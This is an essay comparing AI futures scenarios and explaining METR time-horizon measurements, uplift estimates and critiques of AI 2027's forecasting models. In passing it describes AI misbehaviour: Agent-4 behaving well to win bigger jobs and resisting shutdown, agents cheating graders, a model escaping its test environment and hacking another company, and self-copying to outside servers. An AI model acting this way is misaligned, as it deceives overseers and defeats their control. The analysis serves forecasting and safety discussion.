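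In Plan A, governments give AI systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions around 2040, once people are very sure the systems are aligned. Presidents still set policy, but if one attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Plan A thus recommends letting an AI make an autonomous decision about the use of force. By the end of the scenario, people have handed over so much to AIs that they could no longer switch everything off. Plan A therefore delegates about as much as AI 2027's race ending does, but only after a decade of checking.

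Plan A is a recommendation that contains predictions. Hamamoto reports that the authors recommend carrying out the plan and predict the effects that follow. Astral Codex Ten explains that America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. It is therefore fair to criticise the authors if China's agreement seems unrealistic, but not if the president's wisdom does, because they did not forecast it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, lists the objection that the story "conflates realistic prediction with aspiration". The authors' distinction answers this in principle, but readers have to apply it to each sentence themselves.

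The authors' actual expectations are much gloomier. The 80,000 Hours interview puts their odds of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Hamamoto, working from a supplement by Lifland, gives 3–15%, compared with 25–50% for a race at close to full speed. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 25% under the race, though he says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. Nobody will be able to check the estimates for Plan A unless governments try it.

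### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. The essay has no plot or dated events. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in charge of it throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and government departments to be slow for similar reasons.

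Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. An extremely capable system can still have little effect on the world if nobody gives it access to anything important. They think companies and regulators have good reasons to limit that access and can do so without solving alignment, by restricting a system's permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous or unreliable machinery. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

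Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI prone to pursuing its instructions to a disastrous extreme would botch minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one. This argument applies well to Veld's hospital AI, if the hospital tries it on something harmless first, but much less well to Agent-4, which behaves well in minor jobs in order to get major ones.

AI 2027 also avoids much of the problem of slow adoption by setting its decisive events inside an AI company, OpenBrain, which can let its AI do research without approval from an outside institution such as a hospital. Kokotajlo complained to 80,000 Hours that real AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate them last. He also cited an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company while looking for an answer key. This is evidence that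 containment can fail even at a leading developer, though one failure doesn't show that developers can't learn to prevent others.

Outside the AI companies, the main question is whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that a sufficiently general AI could start work the day after a firm signed a contract, acting as its IT department, connecting itself to the firm's systems and training the staff. The essay accepts that regulation is a very strong reason to expect delay. An AI could presumably fill in the forms for a medical regulator, but it couldn't make the regulator approve them.

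Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing narrows the dispute. In September 2025 they explained that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if someone built it soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about how soon AI that capable might exist and whether people will refrain from giving AI such decisions and control.

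### The disagreement by capability, disposition and delegation

| Scenario | Capability | Disposition | Delegation | Parts from AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veld's scenario | As in AI 2027, but with three American companies close together | One hostile American AI, one honest one | Over a dozen governments adopt the hostile AI, many for weapons | Early 2027, with the close race; then October, when Agent-4 resists shutdown |
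| Plateau | Levels off by late 2026 | Agents cheat their graders | Narrow tasks that people check | Before AI automates research |
| Take-off | Research almost fully automated by summer 2028 | Helpful in one ending, hostile in the other | People approve nearly everything the AI recommends | Slower, with powerful models free to download |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Held at expert level from 2035 | Suspect until shown otherwise | Tightly limited until about 2040, then almost complete | At the American answer to a pause |
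| AI as Normal Technology | Methods may improve fast, useful products more slowly | Mistakes and misuse matter more than scheming | People keep the consequential decisions | When AI leaves the laboratory |

Veld and the AI Futures Project mostly agree about capability but disagree about what a cornered AI would do. Plan A hardly disagrees with AI 2027 about AI, which is unsurprising because largely the same people wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both about delegation, but a reader could accept their view of hospitals and armies and still think AI 2027 is right about what happens inside AI companies.

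### What anyone could know by 2028

Some of these disagreements should be settled fairly soon. By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether the leading American companies are a month apart or much further, at least for the models they release. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is also the end of 2028, so he thinks it is about as likely to happen before then as after. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether it has happened. The Centre for Future Generations' threefold speed-up is a clear threshold, but most of the evidence would be inside the companies, and in Take-off the leading company keeps its best model to itself.

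Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes two testable predictions about AI's abilities. It expects that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-5 needs some political skill to win over Washington, so a clear result on persuasion would be relevant to both forecasts. It wouldn't settle the disagreement, because *AI 2027* holds that an ordinary lobbyist's skill would be enough.

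People can also see how much is delegated to AI, for example whether hospitals still require a doctor's signature and armies an officer's. But slow adoption up to 2028 would be weaker evidence than it seems. In AI 2027 the company automates its own research before most of the economy has changed much, so both accounts would fit a world where hospitals are cautious about delegating to AI while laboratories do it recklessly. The deal in Plan A comes only in 2029, but preparations for such a deal could exist by 2028, such as working devices for verifying what a data centre is doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, those devices would take one or two years to get ready.

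Disposition is harder to judge, because bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. An AI that copies itself to an outside server has shown something about its tendencies, but one that behaves perfectly may be trustworthy or may be waiting for a chance to misbehave. In Take-off, nobody can tell which until 2032. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might change that. Without them, several more years of good behaviour would be much better evidence that an AI isn't careless than that it isn't scheming.

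Other disagreements won't be settled by 2028, whatever happens. Nobody can observe how a superhuman AI bargains until one exists, or how well Plan A would have worked if governments never try it. Whether an AI should ever be able to overrule a president on nuclear weapons is partly a question about who ought to hold power, so better forecasts alone couldn't settle it.

### One path or several

A scenario that follows a single path is good for testing whether a story is coherent. AI 2040 calls this "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. But a single path can't show which of its assumptions matter. Someone who read only AI 2027 might think the outcome depends entirely on Agent-4's goals, or entirely on the race with China, and the text gives little help in deciding which.

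Endings that branch from a shared history make it easier to see which assumption changes the outcome. Take-off's endings differ only in whether the AI systems were sincere, so once people have delegated everything, the systems' disposition decides between prosperity and captivity. Plateau's endings depend on whether one enormous training run succeeds. Veld's scenario is harder to compare with AI 2027 because he changed alignment, government competence and persuasion along with his two main assumptions. His world turns out better than AI 2027's race ending, but we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from competition between companies.

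A set of scenarios can also help someone choose a policy before knowing which future will happen. Requiring a person to approve military strikes would matter in Arms race and in Veld's scenario, and would do little harm in Plateau. In Take-off, the requirement would achieve almost nothing, because the people giving approval have stopped disagreeing with the AI.

A set of scenarios can also mislead readers. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five of similar length, which makes them look equally likely, and it deliberately gave no probabilities. A set can also leave out a whole class of futures, and the Centre's set mostly leaves out those in which AI progresses quickly but is adopted slowly. AI 2040 gives probabilities for its alternative scenarios, which makes them closer to a forecast. But one reader complained in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that they omit an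 obvious possibility, a government takeover of the AI companies.

Agreement between scenarios is weak evidence when the same people contributed to them. In AI 2027, Veld's scenario and the worse ending of Take-off, rival AI systems make a deal and build a joint successor to enforce it. Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, helped choose the events in Veld's scenario and commented on drafts of Take-off. Veld says he took the idea from AI 2027 after his other endings ran into problems, and that he doesn't know whether this reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

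## The measurements behind the predicted dates

Forecasters who predict when AI research will be automated extrapolate mainly from two quantities, time horizon and uplift. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This gives some idea of how far AI is from doing research by itself. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's or a company's work, which gives some idea of how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Much of the data on both comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

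### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, currently 228, that a computer program can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some of the shortest involve looking up a fact online, and the longest would take a person more than a day.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the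 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times without human help. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores. They then fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable AI systems, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β were 0.6, that factor would be about five, and an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

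A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's tests of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

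The time horizon probably overstates how capable AI would be as a worker. The people METR times are new to each problem, like a freelancer or someone in their first week, and a person who already knew the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

### How fast the horizon doubles

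In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the measurements, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year at the version 1.1 rate |
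|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original figures for the earliest models) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year greatly affects any forecast. Version 1.1 gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would require five more doublings, which would take 2.7 years at the long-run rate but only 1.2 years at the rate since 2024. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which falls between those two rates.

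Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 comes from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two versions' uncertainty ranges for the post-2023 doubling time also overlap, running from 129 to 211 days in the original and from 107 to 161 days in the new one.

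But Epoch AI found independent evidence that progress got faster. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index that combines many benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have caused the acceleration. If so, it could have been a single step up to a faster rate, which would not be a reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

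### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without this assumption.

Model 1 replaces log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, which can rise steeply or level off but can't fall. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an AI, and it allows for related tasks being unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for an AI's tendency to get the same result each time it repeats a task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Six runs of an AI on one task therefore give much less information than six independent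 runs would.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by repeatedly holding back some groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them from the rest. Both models did better than the best version of METR's straight-line method on all 12 of their scores.

The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The estimates change most for six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new figures lie outside METR's original margins of error. The methods give almost the same estimates for the strongest systems.

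Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that neither they nor METR use release dates when estimating horizons, so the trend isn't built into the method. They also plotted Model 2's estimate of each AI's overall ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, it matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how AI systems rank and how fast they improve at these tasks, even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

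The shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours is a worry for forecasters, because METR has no tasks longer than that. The curve might flatten again, so that horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or it might steepen, so that horizons would stall while AI kept improving. A forecast that AI will automate coding when its horizon reaches several months depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

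Outside software, task length may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to understanding videos, where the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI success. They also cite a later study that found the same problem across a broad range of paid work.

### Why very long horizons are hard to measure

The last AI system on METR's chart is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

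To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours. Once an AI can do nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few results, and the 50% point may lie beyond the longest task. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do almost all of it.

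Writing longer tasks would improve the measurements, but someone has to time people doing them. METR obtained human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Four attempts at a month-long task would take four months of an expert's time, and any failed attempts would not count toward the average time.

METR also wants each long task to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Real projects of that length usually involve colleagues, customers and changes of plan, which are hard to score with a program. This makes it especially difficult for METR to measure the long horizons that matter most to the forecasts.

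### How much AI speeds people up

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In follow-up work, METR found that newer models speed developers up, but it no longer trusts the trial's design because developers opt out of working without AI. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, a trial of those who remain will understate the speedup.

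Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the one that the trial exposed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had tripled their speed. Speed usually rises more than value because nobody would have bothered to do some of the extra work before. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's trial recorded a slowdown in almost the same months. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial covered different people doing different jobs, but METR itself gives reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents said.

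A company can also measure how much code its staff produce. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if the code were as good and as concise as before. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code gets 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done overall. If coding had taken a third of their time, the formula would give 2.

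Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up researchers would not show how much it speeds up AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and some progress comes from training larger models. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress is therefore far stronger than the claim that it makes programmers twice as fast, though readers could easily confuse the two.

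### Anthropic's rate of progress

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. It adds that outsiders can't reliably infer this acceleration from indirect signs. In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

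METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

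The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts an AI's results on many benchmarks onto one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This calculation includes some unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which excluded the newest internal models.

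The index alone is weak evidence that the pace of progress has doubled. Other reasonable ways of analysing it give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The index also covers well-specified tasks, many of which the models have nearly mastered.

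METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and that AI has probably mattered more since then. Applying the 80% share to the index's figure gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1.7 for the part due to AI when revising its dates.

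Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If 60% of ordinary progress comes from better methods and 40% from more training compute, doubling the total with no extra growth in compute requires methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2). Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. If experiments depend about equally on labour and computing power, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her final estimate is roughly 10, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two figures are surprisingly close, but one comes from a very simple model and the other from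 the kind of self-report that was wrong in 2025.

METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR could list only the kinds of evidence removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

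So the public has a weak measurement and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence is stronger. That assurance is somewhat more credible because Anthropic paid METR nothing, apart from free use of its models for the work, and because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that goodwill. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

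Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one added that the true figure plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

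### Disposition and delegation

Neither time horizons nor uplift measures what an AI is inclined to do. When an agent tricks the scoring program, METR's reviewers correct the score, because they want to know whether the agent could do the task properly. That makes sense for measuring capability, but it removes the cheating from the result. Two AI systems could have the same horizon even if one cheated whenever it could and the other never did. Likewise, if the vending machine test had scored only profit, keeping the customer's refund would have counted as a small success.

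The horizon also can't show how much people will delegate, because METR's agents always have permission to finish the task alone. A horizon measured at a 50% or even an 80% success rate is little use to a hospital deciding whether to let an AI prescribe drugs. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

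Uplift depends partly on delegation. Code output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. A company with an equally good model would presumably record a smaller gain if its engineers had to approve every step. But the size of the gain doesn't show which decisions the engineers handed over. A team that lets the AI write routine tests could report the same uplift as a team that lets it rewrite its own monitoring software.

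## The models that turn measurements into dates

A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding also has to decide how long a horizon full automation would require and how quickly horizons will grow until then. Nobody can measure either yet, and different reasonable choices change the predicted date by years.

### From four hours to a year of work

Suppose AI systems can do four-hour tasks, and a forecaster thinks full automation requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon has to grow 500 times, which is about nine doublings (2⁹ = 512). That takes 36 months if each doubling takes four months, and 63 months if each takes seven.

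Growth might instead be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Nine of them add up to

4 × (1 − 0.9⁹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 24.5 months,

which is almost a year less than at a steady four months each.

In the same formula, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings n increases, so the total can never exceed 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite 40 months from now and passes every finite target before then.

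| Target horizon | Doublings from 4 hours | At a steady 4 months each | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 9 | 36 months | 24.5 months |
| 2 million hours (1,000 working years) | 19 | 76 months | 34.6 months |
| 2 billion hours (a million working years) | 29 | 116 months | 38.1 months |

The starting point also matters less on the accelerating curve. Starting from four seconds instead of four hours would delay the one-year target by 11 months, compared with 47 months at the steady rate. The forecast depends almost entirely on how much less time each doubling takes than the last. If the reduction were 5% instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months instead of 40.

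### The April 2025 models

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* supplement uses two methods to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, works like the example above. It starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a typical doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, about six doublings more, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones. Both gave the exponential and superexponential curves a probability of roughly 40% each, and they added a few months for the AI to become cheap. A program then ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs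 at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, to produce a spread of dates.

The program also allows for AI speeding up the research that improves AI. Let m₀ be the speed-up at the start, m₁ the speed-up once a superhuman coder exists, and p the fraction of the journey completed. The speed of research on algorithms is then

V = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^p.

The program averages V with 1, because this kind of help doesn't make computing power grow faster. If the average is 1.5, one calendar day counts as a day and a half of progress, which raises V for the next day. With m₀ = 1.1 and, say, m₁ = 5, research on algorithms would be about 2.3 times as fast halfway through, and overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

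Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the more complicated method, benchmarks and gaps. Its first step is to estimate when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. The horizon then grows until AI can do month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. After that, AI must cross several gaps between those projects and a real engineer's job, such as handling much larger bodies of code, working without constant feedback, and becoming faster and cheaper. The forecasters guessed how long each gap would take. By their central estimates, the horizon stage takes about 18 months and the gaps about 24, not counting any speed-up from AI. In Lifland's version, removing that speed-up delays the median date by four years.

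The forecasting company FutureSearch, which also contributed dates to the supplement, used the same method and got a median of 2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, it accepts the forecast for RE-Bench but stresses how much would remain to be done. A system that does well on RE-Bench can write about 500 lines of code on a problem that takes a skilled person eight hours. A superhuman coder has to do every coding task in AI research, 30 times as fast as a leading company's best engineer. *Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people have repeatedly discovered new gaps after AI crossed the ones they knew about. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but concedes that people once thought chess required general intelligence.

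### The takeoff multipliers

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates the time from there to superintelligence. It divides the path into milestones, including a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes a company's human researchers unnecessary. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI help or extra computing power. They then divided that time by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research on algorithms. The multiplier rises as the AI improves.

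Suppose, for illustration, that a step would take people four years, and that AI speeds up the work 5 times at the beginning and 25 times at the end. If the multiplier grows steadily in percentage terms as the work advances, the step takes

48 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 4.8 months.

Any mistake in the multipliers therefore has a large effect on the result. With multipliers half as big, the same step would take more than nine months. In April 2025 nobody could measure how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, because none existed, so these figures rest on judgement much more than METR's horizons do.

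### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined the timelines supplement and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI, but the critique is mainly about model building, which is part of a physicist's work.

The most serious complaint is that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at a time that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. That time is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage per doubling, or 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months with the supplement's figures. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because the simulations with exponential growth depend on the starting point.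 So a large part of the model's probability, though not all of it, was insensitive to the evidence.

titotal accepts that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later, but wants a good reason for choosing it. The supplement suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal finds this weak, since AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. Another argument in the supplement was that companies had begun releasing their models sooner after training them. titotal points out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve. Lifland removed that argument.

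Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the general idea, replying that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because someone who can manage 100-year tasks has few new skills to learn. titotal answered that, under the supplement's central figures, an AI would go from mastering 1,000-year tasks to mastering 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, before any speed-up from AI research. People learn to handle bigger projects through years of study, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is a new training run. titotal also suspected that the curve included some of the benefit of faster research twice.

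I̶n this exchange, Lifland and Kokotajlo have a decent argument for some acceleration, but not for this amount of it.

The supplement fixed the shrinkage at 10% in every simulation, although it is one of the most important numbers in the model. Lifland's next version let it vary.

The formula for AI's help with research also gives strange results when titotal runs it backwards. It implies that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated in the same supplement that AI tools had made research on algorithms only 3–30% faster. In the formula, all progress grows with AI's help, so going back in time also shrinks the contribution of human researchers. One reader suggested adding a constant human part to a growing AI part, which would avoid the problem.

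In other places the text and the code did not match. The curve labelled exponential in the supplement is superexponential, because the program adds the research speed-up to every curve. The supplement also fits an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which reaches the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. But the program uses dates the forecasters chose themselves instead of that fit, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding those ranges in a table, but still thought readers would get the wrong impression.

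Lifland replied that the fit had informed his judgement and that forecasters should adjust for what they know outside the data. He had a good point about the fit, because without an assumed ceiling the curve levels off at a score of about 0.5, and METR's own reference solutions already score 1. He also agreed that the RE-Bench stage may not belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon data.

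### The graph

AI 2027 included a graph of steeply rising time horizons. Scott Alexander called the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo also shared it. When new AI systems were close to the graph's line, Kokotajlo presented this as weak evidence for the forecast.

But the line didn't come from either model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the models used 10%. One point was at 30 minutes instead of 15, and leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 made the curve fit better. Lifland told titotal that the line was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the graph did not represent them well, and apologised.

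This is a worse mistake than a bad parameter, which readers can change if they disagree with it. Readers who check new data against the wrong line learn nothing about the forecast.

### Six curves through the same data

METR's original graph had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them. The dates below are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' targets.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months of work) | Lifland's target (10 years of work) |
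|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these. The point is that the data could not choose between them, so a forecaster's prior beliefs had to.

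Later measurements rule out the two fastest curves. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours. In May 2026, even the top of METR's uncertainty range for the best AI system it had tested was 55 hours, at the easier 50% success rate. The long-run exponential looks too slow, since horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. The remaining forecasts, in the middle of the table, still span several years.

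Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the errors, but kept their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model, which he had put online shortly before the critique appeared, gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25–40%. He defended publishing an imperfect model as the "least bad" one available, since it let people see his reasoning and improve on it. This is a good argument for publishing the model but not much of one for trusting its dates, and Lifland agreed that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust them.

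### The December 2025 model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines forecasts of timelines and takeoff. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power to do the same work counts as a doubling of effective compute.

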